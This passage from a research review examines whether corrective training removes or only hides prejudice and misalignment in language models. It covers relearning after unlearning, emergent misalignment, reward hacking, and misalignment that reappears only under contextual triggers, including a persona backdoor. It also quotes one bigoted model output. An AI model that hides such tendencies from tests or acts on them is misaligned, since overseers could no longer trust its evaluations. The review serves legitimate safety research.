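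This is the most direct evidence in these studies that outputs that look unbiased can hide differences in how a model represents people, but it is less clear that the differences are prejudices. The smaller Gemma represented White and Black users as more expert than Hispanic and Asian ones, while the larger Gemma gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users. Neither pattern matches a familiar ranking of groups. The paper is also slightly inconsistent, since its main text reports differences by race and gender but a caption reports no significant ones. In Llama, the rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones, so the direction doesn't measure the same thing in every model.

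### Word statistics or a disposition

Critics have long argued that the IAT, when given to people, measures what they have been exposed to, which may differ from what they think of a group. The objection is stronger for language models. Apsel and Jones point out that very simple programs, which record only which words occur near each other, reproduce many of the associations that people show on the IAT. These programs have no disposition to treat anyone worse, so the score can't by itself be evidence of one.

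The instructions add to the doubt, because the natural way for a model to do well when asked to write "Julia" or "Ben" after "wedding" is to guess which pairing people would expect. A fair-minded person who knows the stereotype could give the same answer. Bai and colleagues partly accept this. They don't necessarily want a model without such associations, because it might be unable to recognize a stereotype. They recommend the test as a first sign of where to look.

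The studies answer the objection about word statistics by testing the models' decisions. GPT-4's association scores predicted which person it would give the worse role to better than a measure based on numerical representations of the words. The dialect experiments didn't ask for associations, and the models still gave people worse jobs and harsher verdicts because of how they spoke. A verdict affects a defendant in much the same way whether or not it came from word statistics. Everything a language model does depends on patterns in text, so the useful question is whether a pattern affects how the model treats people.

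That reply holds for the dialect results but only partly for the word test. The evidence linking associations to decisions comes from one older model, GPT-4, which did both tasks in the same prompt, and some of the decisions were barely more than word pairing. Makovska and colleagues and Arzaghi and colleagues both found that unlearning changed a model's associations much more than its decisions, which suggests that the two are only loosely connected. I would treat a high association score as a reason to test the model's decisions, and a low score as only weak evidence that those decisions are unbiased.

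### What would count as evidence of an orientation

For a test of unstated bias to count as evidence of an orientation, its results have to rule out several simpler explanations. In the invented case, a tester would need to show that:

- The model connects the cue with the Velmari. If "black" can mean a colour, a Velmari surname can also be the name of a river. The tester can try several cues, or check the activations as Sun and colleagues did.
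- The answers lean against the Velmari. Fewer "unknown" answers aren't enough, so the tester has to count hostile and favourable answers separately from refusals.
- The lean concerns the Velmari in particular. The same story with an equally informative detail about another people should produce a different result. Otherwise the model may be suspicious of anyone it learns something about.
- The lean affects treatment. The model should make worse decisions about Velmari people in tasks that don't reuse the words from the association test, and in separate conversations.
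- The lean extends across subjects. Suspicion of Velmari tenants alone could be a single belief about tenants. Worse references, harsher verdicts and less careful medical advice would be much harder to explain that way.

The dialect experiments come closest to meeting these conditions, but they tested models that are now old. The caste results in ImplicitBBQ meet the first two conditions and part of the third, but they come from a single format, in which a model answers questions about short stories and nobody gains or loses anything.

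Testing a correction requires taking the same measurements before and after it, and comparing them with measurements from a copy of the model trained on neutral text. The test decisions should not involve the subjects of the corrected claims. If a developer has corrected claims about flats and clinics, a choice between a Velmari and a non-Velmari job applicant is a better test than a choice between two such tenants. The tester should record the probability of each choice as well as the choice itself, since a prejudice can weaken considerably before the model picks a different person.

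## What returns after corrective training

The tests described so far measure a model soon after a correction. But developers keep training their models, customers fine-tune them, and users write prompts that no tester anticipated. A model that judges Velmari tenants fairly during the test could become hostile toward them again after any of these.

A corrected model that gives fair answers may have lost its hostility. Or the correction may have suppressed the hostility but left it in the weights, where a little further training can restore it. The hostility may also reappear only when a prompt resembles the text the model learned it from, such as an angry forum thread about Velmari neighbours. A tester can't distinguish these cases with ordinary questions, and so needs two more measurements.

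| State of the hostility | Ordinary questions | Prompts that resemble the hostile text | After brief retraining on a few hostile claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Fair | Fair | Other claims return no faster than in a model that was never hostile |
| Suppressed | Fair | Fair | Other claims return quickly |
| Surviving in some contexts | Fair | Hostile | Other claims probably return quickly |

Researchers have tried both measurements, but on facts or on general misalignment, not on hostility towards a group.

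### The relearning measurement

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the training text had said so. If an unlearning method really removes this fact, the weights it leaves behind should be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. In symbols,

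I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ are the weights after the original training, and U(θ) are the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger approximate it by retraining:

1. They collect facts that a model knows but that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unconnected events.
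2. They make the model unlearn all of them.
3. They retrain it on four fifths of the facts (628 of them).
4. They test it on the remaining fifth (157).

The 628 facts contain no information about the other 157. If retraining on the 628 lets the model answer questions about the 157, the answers must already have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid whatever kept the model from giving them.

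They ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text. Another, RMU, disturbs the model's activations on the unwanted material and preserves them elsewhere. The last trains the model on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a change of format was part of the test. The result is a ratio:

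recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies refer to the 157 facts left out of the retraining. The recovery rate was above 88% with every method for facts from the model's original training, including dates of twentieth-century events, exam questions and hazardous technical knowledge. Even when Deeb and Roger made RMU's unlearning so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the unwanted dates.

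The ratio overstates recovery somewhat because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 75% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 66%, the recovery rate is 88%. But with four options per question, guessing alone would score about 25%. Above that level, the unlearned model has recovered 41 of 50 percentage points, or 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

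The results differed for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% may mean almost nothing came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind.

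If an experiment fine-tunes a model to be hostile to an invented people and then corrects it, the result may not apply to prejudices the model learned from human writing. The same correction might completely remove the fine-tuned hostility but only suppress those prejudices.

A model might also hide each fact separately, in which case retraining on some facts might not reveal others. To test this, Deeb and Roger first taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half, while requiring it to keep similar facts about other invented people. The knowledge therefore remained in the early layers. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test could miss facts hidden in entirely different parts of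 a model. Although a high recovery rate shows that information remained, a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone.

### How little retraining it takes

Later studies retrain models on less of the forgotten material, or none of it. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers made Llama 3.2 3B unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on only 10% or 30% of them, and much of the rest returned. Retraining on harmless data also restored some of the forgotten knowledge in most of the unlearned models, so a customer who fine-tunes a model could undo a correction by accident.

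*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test to 18 whole concepts instead of separate facts. After erasing a concept from Gemma 2 2B, the researchers retrained the model on paragraphs about the concept that left out the answers to the test questions. Accuracy on those questions had stopped rising by the second pass through the paragraphs for the two erasure methods they tracked. This design is easier to adapt to a group, since a tester could retrain a corrected model on ordinary descriptions of Velmari towns and food, then check whether the claims about wrecked flats come back.

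The harmless text may not need to be about the same subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines benign relearning as the recovery of forgotten material after training on data that doesn't overlap with it, and attributes this recovery to syntax. If that applies to stereotypes, sentences with the same structure as "Velmari tenants wreck the flats they rent" could weaken a correction even when they are about dogs and gardens.

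In a contrary result, *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a model edited so that it no longer completed a certain text with a secret. The suppression persisted after training on background text from the same domain that never contained the secret, but a single step of training on the secret itself brought the secret's probability back above 90%. The kind of correction and the kind of later text both seem to matter, though these experiments differ in too many ways to separate their effects.

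The single step is less informative than it sounds. The unedited model needed two steps to reach the same probability, and a model that had never known the secret might also learn it within a few steps. Deeb and Roger make this objection to all tests based on the speed of relearning, because without a comparison we can't tell how fast a model must relearn something to suggest that it had kept the knowledge.

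A similar problem affects the test in *BLADE* (2026), which introduces a new unlearning method. When a judge model graded the answers on one benchmark, BLADE scored far better than seven other methods. It did worse after the researchers retrained the model on everything it was supposed to forget, but this retraining may have taught the model the facts again.

A better comparison is a model that never saw the unwanted material. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses such models, trained from the start on filtered data, as a "gold standard". It compares them with models that only suppress an ability and with "distilled" models, which start from random weights and learn to imitate a suppressed model. The idea is that a new model can learn only what the old one's outputs convey, so knowledge missing from those outputs should mostly not transfer. Distillation takes a lot of compute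 because it amounts to training a model again.

### Untraining and unlearning

A developer has to decide what a correction should remove before asking whether it lasts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals.

- Untraining removes the effect of particular examples. The result should match a model trained on everything except those examples.
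- Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes the whole behaviour or concept that the examples represent. The result should match a model trained without any example of it, including those the developer never found.

One example of the difference between untraining and unlearning uses a dataset with many circles and a few stars. The developer selects two circles and one star for removal. A perfectly untrained model still recognizes the two circles, because it can learn about circles from the remaining ones, but no longer recognizes the star. A perfectly unlearned model recognizes neither circles nor stars.

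The amount that untraining changes depends on how much the model relied on the examples. Triantafillou and colleagues use an existing measure of memorization:

memorization of an example = P(right answer, trained with it) − P(right answer, trained without it)

"Right" here means matching the training data, which could contain a hostile claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the time a model says a Velmari family ruined Harbour Bank, and that it would say so 5% of the time if it had never read the few articles making this accusation. The memorization score is 75 points, and untraining those articles would remove most of the belief.

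The claim about wrecked flats could be different. The model might endorse it 80% of the time, and still endorse it 75% of the time without the posts that state it, because so much other text shows contempt for the Velmari. The score would then be only 5 points, and even perfectly untraining those posts would barely change the belief. So if the claims have a common source, a developer who wants to remove the claim about flats needs unlearning, even if nobody cares about the other nineteen claims.

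Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when researchers had found only part of the corruption. Anyone correcting a prejudice is in that position, because nobody can collect all the text that conveys it. They also cite a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can stop a model from producing a particular sentence but shift the probability to paraphrases with the same meaning. But in another study they mention, making a model unlearn instructions for theft also weakened its instructions for making bombs. The researchers suggest that harmful answers of different kinds are related. If so, the correction reached a source common to both.

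The definition may not cover orientations towards groups, because it requires an identifiable set of training examples without which the model would lack the behaviour. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because they may arise from many different kinds of example. An orientation towards the Velmari could also come from several kinds, such as openly hostile posts and stories in which the Velmari character is always the suspect. Filtering out both might leave little text about the Velmari.

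### Quick recovery from misalignment

Experiments on emergent misalignment test whether a few examples can reverse a broad tendency, and at first sight they seem to. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on correct answers.

Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, within 35 steps. The paper reports using 120 examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same research, gives 30 steps, which fits 120 examples in batches of four. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps.

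These rates come from 44 prompts chosen because they can bring out misaligned answers. On a broader set of harmful behaviours, every kind became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original domain reverse the bad training more effectively, while examples from other domains mainly suppress its spread.

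This would favour correcting specific claims about a group over training the model in general kindness. A model that has learned to be polite about everybody could still retain the specific claims about the Velmari.

### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues also looked for the internal cause. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared the activity of about 2.1 million features before and after GPT-4o learned to give bad answers, then tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most by adding them to the model's activations or subtracting them.

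One feature controlled misalignment more strongly than any other. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature because, in the model's original training text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made their answers less harmful.

OpenAI reports that training on correct answers suppresses this feature's activity, which realigns the model. The feature itself probably remains. OpenAI built its autoencoder from activations on original training text, so the model could represent such characters before it was trained on insecure code. After corrective training, the model seems less likely to act as one of these characters but still able to.

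The toxic persona feature can also reveal changes that tests of behaviour miss. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model trained to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but the feature was more active than before.

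A tester could use such a feature to check a corrected model. If training on hostile claims raises an internal feature, and the correction reduces hostile answers but not the feature, the hostility is probably still there. But the toxic persona feature tracks bad characters in general, so it could stay low in a model that is still prejudiced against the Velmari. Many otherwise decent people hold prejudices, and models learn from their writing too.

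### A challenge from response length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how much the quick recovery proves. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Each phase used the same 6,000 questions, and only the answers changed. During each phase, they regularly asked the model eight harmless questions and had another model judge 50 answers to each question.

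The first phase made the model misaligned. The safe advice reversed this within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when the risky advice came back, so very little training seemed to have produced a lasting fix.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the two about equally long, the model became misaligned again in the third phase, so its apparent resistance came at least partly from the length of the safe answers. They report similar results with medical advice.

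It is less clear whether the model still recovered quickly once the lengths matched. The paper's abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappeared, but a caption says that the model realigned soon after the change. The evidence best supports the narrower conclusion that a realigned model isn't immune to the same bad data. It doesn't refute OpenAI's result, which involved a different model and mainly code, but anyone repeating that experiment should check the lengths.

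Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal sign of misalignment in how their adapters' weights changed during training. They did not examine activation features, so this result is not direct evidence about the toxic persona.

The same mistake would be easy to make when correcting claims about a group. Hostile statements are usually shorter than fair ones, as in the Ukrainian benchmark, so a model trained on the fair ones might learn to write more whenever the Velmari come up. Using replies of equal length and a control model trained on long neutral replies would show how much of the improvement depends on the content.

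### What models say about themselves after correction

A developer might ask a corrected model whether it is still harmful. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then realigned the models by training them on correct answers to the trivia questions or on secure code.

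The three measures each run from 0 to 1. For harmfulness, the models answered 320 prompts designed to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice, and only the worst of ten answers to each prompt counted. For intentions, the models chose between harmful and harmless options in hypothetical situations. For self-assessment, they rated themselves on traits such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The scores given here are averages over the three model sizes.

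| Measure | Trivia models, misaligned → realigned | Code models, misaligned → realigned |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.39 → 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 → 0.09 | 0.19 → 0.05 |
| Self-assessed harmfulness | 0.62 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.23 |

Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that models can recognize changes in their own alignment. Across 15 models, the correlation between measured and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79. But that figure includes the original and misaligned models, which differ greatly in harmfulness. After realignment, the trivia models' stated intentions were almost entirely harmless, while their worst answers were still quite harmful.

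The gap came mostly from the smaller models. Realignment reduced harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18 in the largest trivia model. In the smallest code model, harmfulness rose from 0.21 to 0.23, a difference too small to mean much. Counting only the worst of ten answers makes every model look more harmful than it usually is, but that seems appropriate because the aim is to find a tendency the model rarely shows.

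Because it includes prompts about stereotypes, this study is more relevant to hostility towards groups than most work on emergent misalignment. But these scores combine stereotypes with insults, crime and other subjects, so they don't show which of them remained. If a corrected model says it has nothing against the Velmari, it is reasonable to check that statement against its decisions, as with any other direct answer.

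### Misalignment that survives in context

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a correction can make a tendency disappear from ordinary tests while it remains in certain contexts. They tested three ways of preventing or reversing emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the bad data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that excuses the bad behaviour. All three worked well on the usual test questions.

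The mixing experiments combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. The researchers then asked the eight standard questions about unrelated subjects, such as what the model would wish for. They asked them once without special instructions and once with an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code.

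| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard format | GPT-4o, coding format | GPT-4.1, standard format | GPT-4.1, coding format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o that had not been trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers, even in the coding format, so the format alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in that format. A tester who used only the standard questions would have cleared nearly all of these models.

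Results on individual questions were less predictable. On the question about a wish, GPT-4o sometimes gave misaligned answers less often as the share of insecure code rose. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra models to check this and concluded that the decrease wasn't due to chance. A test with one or two questions could therefore rank models in the wrong order.

The cue can also be a topic. Another experiment trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user asked about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. The model's score on a general test of truthfulness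 didn't fall.

This is closer to the case of a social group, because a topic triggers the bad behaviour. A model may have read respectful text about the Velmari in encyclopedias and hostile text about them in arguments over housing. It might then answer questions about Velmari history fairly but not questions about rent.

### Training on good examples afterwards

The second set of experiments comes closest to a correction. Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In the coding format the rate was about ten times as high but still only 0.41%, and nearly all the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

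The remaining 0.41% is small, roughly ten answers out of the 2,400 that the researchers collected from three trained copies of the model, with 100 answers per question from each. They found the same pattern with another set of harmless data and another model, so it is unlikely to be chance. Still, this correction removed far more misalignment than mixing did. This suggests that later training on good examples works well against misalignment from recent fine-tuning but may leave traces of it in the original context.

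Corrective training may leave more misalignment behind when the misalignment came from more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat in training. After safety training based on human feedback, the models no longer showed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which they carried out tasks by themselves. The safety training had used chat-like prompts, so it seems to have worked best in the setting it covered. If prejudice behaves the same way, a developer who corrects a chatbot's answers about the Velmari could leave the same model biased when it sorts rental applications.

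### Excusing the behaviour during training

Earlier experiments suggested that training a model on insecure code does little harm if the user in the training data requests the code for a security class. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for standard questions, but when they presented the questions as class material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. One answer to a question about gender roles was "Women belong in the kitchen." GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

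Inoculation prompting uses a similar excuse. Developers add an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour seem expected, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope training will link the behaviour to the instruction instead of changing the model's general character. Jose and Stastny used such an instruction to stop the effects of reward hacking from spreading.

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler when prompts use a special format. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name in 31% of its answers when asked its own. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models gave his name nearly every time that instruction was present and almost never without it. Some also gave it after the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters."

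This could be a problem for a developer who has to train on text that contains hostile claims. Including an instruction such as "you are quoting a bigot" during training might keep the hostility out of ordinary conversation. But if the results carry over, a user who later tells the model not to sound like a bigot might trigger it. The effect varied greatly between copies of the model and between instructions.

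Models gave fewer misaligned answers when training resembled their normal behaviour. In one experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 under the original instruction gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when it had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training examples lowered the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

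### Why a correction can miss some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that bad examples teach a model both a general tendency to misbehave and a tendency to misbehave in particular contexts, because each helps the model predict the examples. When GPT-4o was trained only on insecure code, about 20% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, compared with 65% when the prompts resembled code. Training on harmless conversations counteracts the general tendency, but it has much less effect on the tendency tied to code because those conversations contain little code.

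Mixing good and bad data may encourage a model to behave badly only when the text looks like the bad examples. That behavior fits both kinds of example, whereas being generally good or generally bad would fit only one.

A correction should therefore cover the contexts in which the model probably learned the hostility. For the Velmari, that could mean writing fair replies as forum comments, newspaper columns and landlords' emails, as well as answers to polite questions. The tests should use different examples of the same contexts. Even then, nobody can test every possible cue, and nobody knows exactly where a model trained on much of the internet picked up a prejudice.

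### What would have to hold for groups

Hostile claims about a group are related to each other, unlike the facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment. A model that was never hostile may well start producing other hostile claims about the Velmari after training on a few, just as training on partisan posts made small models more hostile to outsiders in general. So the return of claims that weren't in the retraining data doesn't by itself show that the correction only suppressed them.

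A tester needs to retrain both the corrected model and a never-hostile model on the same hostile claims and compare the results. In an invented example, both models endorse held-out claims about the Velmari 5% of the time before retraining. After brief retraining on three hostile claims, the corrected model endorses the held-out claims 60% of the time and the never-hostile model 20%. The 40-point difference is evidence that hostile content remained in the corrected model's weights. If both models instead rise to 20%, the test provides no such evidence.

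Even the 40 points wouldn't prove that the claims share a source. The facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment were unrelated, yet many returned together because the same unlearning had suppressed them all. To distinguish a shared prejudice from shared suppression, researchers could make the model unlearn unrelated dates in the same run. If retraining on hostile claims also brings back the dates, the retraining has undone the suppression in general. If only claims about the Velmari return, a source specific to those claims becomes more likely.

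The hostility in an experiment must also have the same origin as the prejudice it stands for. OpenAI reversed a tendency that came from brief fine-tuning, whereas prejudice in a released model usually comes from its original training, which Deeb and Roger's results suggest makes it harder to remove. But a comparison with a model that was never hostile requires an invented people, because every large model has already been trained on text about real groups. Researchers could meet both requirements by training small models from scratch, including hostile text about an invented people for only some of them, and then correcting the hostile ones.

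The results on context apply only if a model's hostility depends on recognizable settings. The large differences between languages in the Ukrainian experiments make this plausible. Researchers could test this by putting the same choice between a Velmari and a non-Velmari tenant into a neutral question, a forum thread and a landlord's email, before and after a correction. They would also need versions about another group, because an angry forum thread might make a model harsher towards anyone.

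## Changing the internal representations that carry an orientation

A developer who corrects claims one at a time depends on each correction to spread. The developer could instead look for an internal representation that the claims and decisions share, and change that. Suppose a model's activations shift in a particular direction whenever it reads a Velmari name, and the model then judges the applicant more harshly. Cancelling the shift should affect every decision that depends on it, including decisions on subjects nobody tested.

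Wu and colleagues found roughly this kind of direction for beliefs about the self. With a social group, the shift is harder to interpret because it might represent the model's knowledge that the applicant is Velmari, its low opinion of the Velmari, or both.

### Estimating a direction

Fuentes and Mueller found their expertise direction by subtracting a model's average activations on one set of texts from its average on a contrasting set. Researchers can use the same method to find a direction for a group. For example, they might make two versions of each of 100 job applications, one with a typically Velmari name and one with a typical majority name. The qualifications are the same in both sets, so they should cancel out.

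Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, add two steps. They divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation, so that numbers which vary a lot anyway don't dominate, and then scale the result to length 1. If u is this direction and v is an activation, the dot product v·u measures how far v lies along u. There are two common ways to edit v:

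projecting the direction out: v′ = v − (v·u)u

setting it to a fixed value: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the fixed value. Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.

In a real model, v has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average activation is (5, 5) for the Velmari copies and (2, 1) for the majority copies. If we skip the division by standard deviations, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The two averages lie at 7 and 2 along u, and b is 4.5. The table follows two equally qualified applicants.

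| | Velmari applicant | Majority applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before the edit | (6, 3) | (3, −1) |
| Position along u | 6 | 1 |
| After projecting u out | (2.4, −1.8) | (2.4, −1.8) |
| After setting the position to 4.5 | (5.1, 1.8) | (5.1, 1.8) |

Both edits make the two applicants identical. Projecting out moves them to 0 along u, which is below both groups' averages and may stop later layers from working properly. The midpoint lies between the two averages, so it is a less unusual value. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that projecting out left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, while the midpoint edit did not.

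The edit would preserve any part of a better-qualified applicant's advantage that is orthogonal to u, but remove any part that lies along u.

These edits happen while the model runs and don't change its weights, so anyone who runs the model without the edits gets the old behaviour back.

### Group information and group valuation

Group information is whatever lets a model work out that someone is Velmari. Group valuation is the model's tendency to judge that person better or worse for being Velmari, which is much closer to an orientation. Removing group information may make the model's choices fair without changing its group valuation, much as a prejudiced recruiter who never sees applicants' names may choose fairly and remain just as prejudiced.

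Decisions alone can't reveal which of the two an edit removed, but other tests can.

| Test | Group information removed | Group valuation removed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between a Velmari and a majority applicant | No preference | No preference |
| Pick out the Velmari names in a list | Fails | Succeeds |
| Judge a hostile claim that names the Velmari | May still agree | Disagrees |
| Notice that a landlord rejects every Velmari applicant | May fail | Succeeds |

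The direction a researcher finds depends largely on which texts they contrast. Contrasting texts that contain Velmari names with texts that contain majority names should give a direction for group information. But if the model's activations include some contempt whenever a Velmari name appears, the average difference will also include that contempt.

Removing group information can also have drawbacks. Sun and colleagues reduced biased word pairings by doing the opposite, strengthening a model's representation of race.

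### Hiring with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks began with hiring tests in which language models had looked fair. Each résumé appeared several times with different names and pronouns. The gap between two groups was the difference in the share of candidates the model recommended for interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

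With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions, racial and gender gaps reached 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Information about Meta produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

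The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but they were about as large when it was deleted. The models treated equally qualified people differently, though they weren't showing hostility towards the groups that most bias researchers worry about. The same method could detect a gap in either direction.

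The anti-bias instructions were also unpredictable. The figures above are averages over all four, and with some individual instructions the gap reached 15 points. Having the three commercial models write out brief reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt required them to be very selective. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the name and pronoun changed.

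These models are more than a year old, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current ones. The more lasting lesson is that a fair result on a simple prompt did not predict a fair result on a realistic one.

Karvonen and Marks tested the internal edit on four open-weight models because it requires access to activations. They estimated directions for race and gender from short invented scenarios, then set the activations to the midpoint along each direction, at every layer and token, while the models judged real résumés. The race and gender gaps in the models' judgments usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5.

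The edit also worked when the résumés gave no names. Some listed membership of an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and edits using directions estimated from other texts reduced this preference. This is good evidence that the race direction represents more than a list of names.

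| Model | Change on MMLU, in points | Interview rate with realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Only the smallest model's score fell much on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that is unlikely to fully explain the change in Gemma 3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising only the less favoured half of the candidates would lift the average by 6 points, and doing so for both race and gender would lift it by 12. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably made this model more lenient towards everyone.

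The edit acted on group information, since the directions came from differences in the candidates' race and gender, and every candidate was moved to the same point regardless of which group the model favoured. Karvonen and Marks limit their claim to the influence of race and gender on decisions, and note that an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving. They do not report whether the edited models could still identify a candidate's race. After a similar edit, a model might interview Velmari applicants fairly and still endorse all twenty false claims about them.

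### A race subspace that did not travel well

A model may represent race along more than one direction. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a subspace, a set of many directions, that represents race in two small models. The models used grades, activities and recommendation letters to decide whether to admit fictional applicants to American universities. Only the applicant's name suggested a race.

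To find the subspace, a training program takes two applicants, s and t, and swaps part of t's activation for the same part of s's:

H′ = P⊥H(t) + PH(s)

H is the activation, P keeps the part inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The program adjusts the subspace until this swap changes the decision about t as giving t the other applicant's name would. In Gemma 2B, swapping within a subspace of 500 dimensions out of 2,048 produced the decision expected from the name change up to 85% of the time.

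The bias score compares decisions on the same qualifications with Asian, Black, Latino and White names. An acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The score is the standard deviation of each profile's four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if the name never changes the decision and 50 if every profile gets two acceptances and two rejections.

| Gemma 2B, admissions | Bias score | Change in admission rate, in points |
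|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.54 | – |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 19.60 | −25.2 |
| Instruction to ignore affirmative action | 0.00 | −55.4 |
| Race subspace set to its average | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Race subspace projected out | 2.60 | +7.6 |

The perfect score in the third row comes from a model that rejected everyone, so the score means little without the admission rate. Both edits to the subspace reduced the bias and kept the model usable. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size also made Gemma reject everyone, so the choice of subspace mattered.

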